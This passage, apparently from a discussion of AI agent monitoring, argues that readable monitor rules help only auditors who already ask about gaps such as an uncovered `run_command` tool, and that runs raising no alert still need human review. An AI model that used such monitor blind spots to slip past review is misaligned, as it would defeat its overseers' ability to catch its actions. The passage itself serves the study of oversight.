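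This helps only an auditor who thinks to ask about `run_command`, so the reply answers the objection only for gaps that somebody has already considered. Showing those known gaps next to each rule would reduce false confidence about them. People still have to review runs that raised no alert to find the other gaps, and readable rules don't reduce that work.
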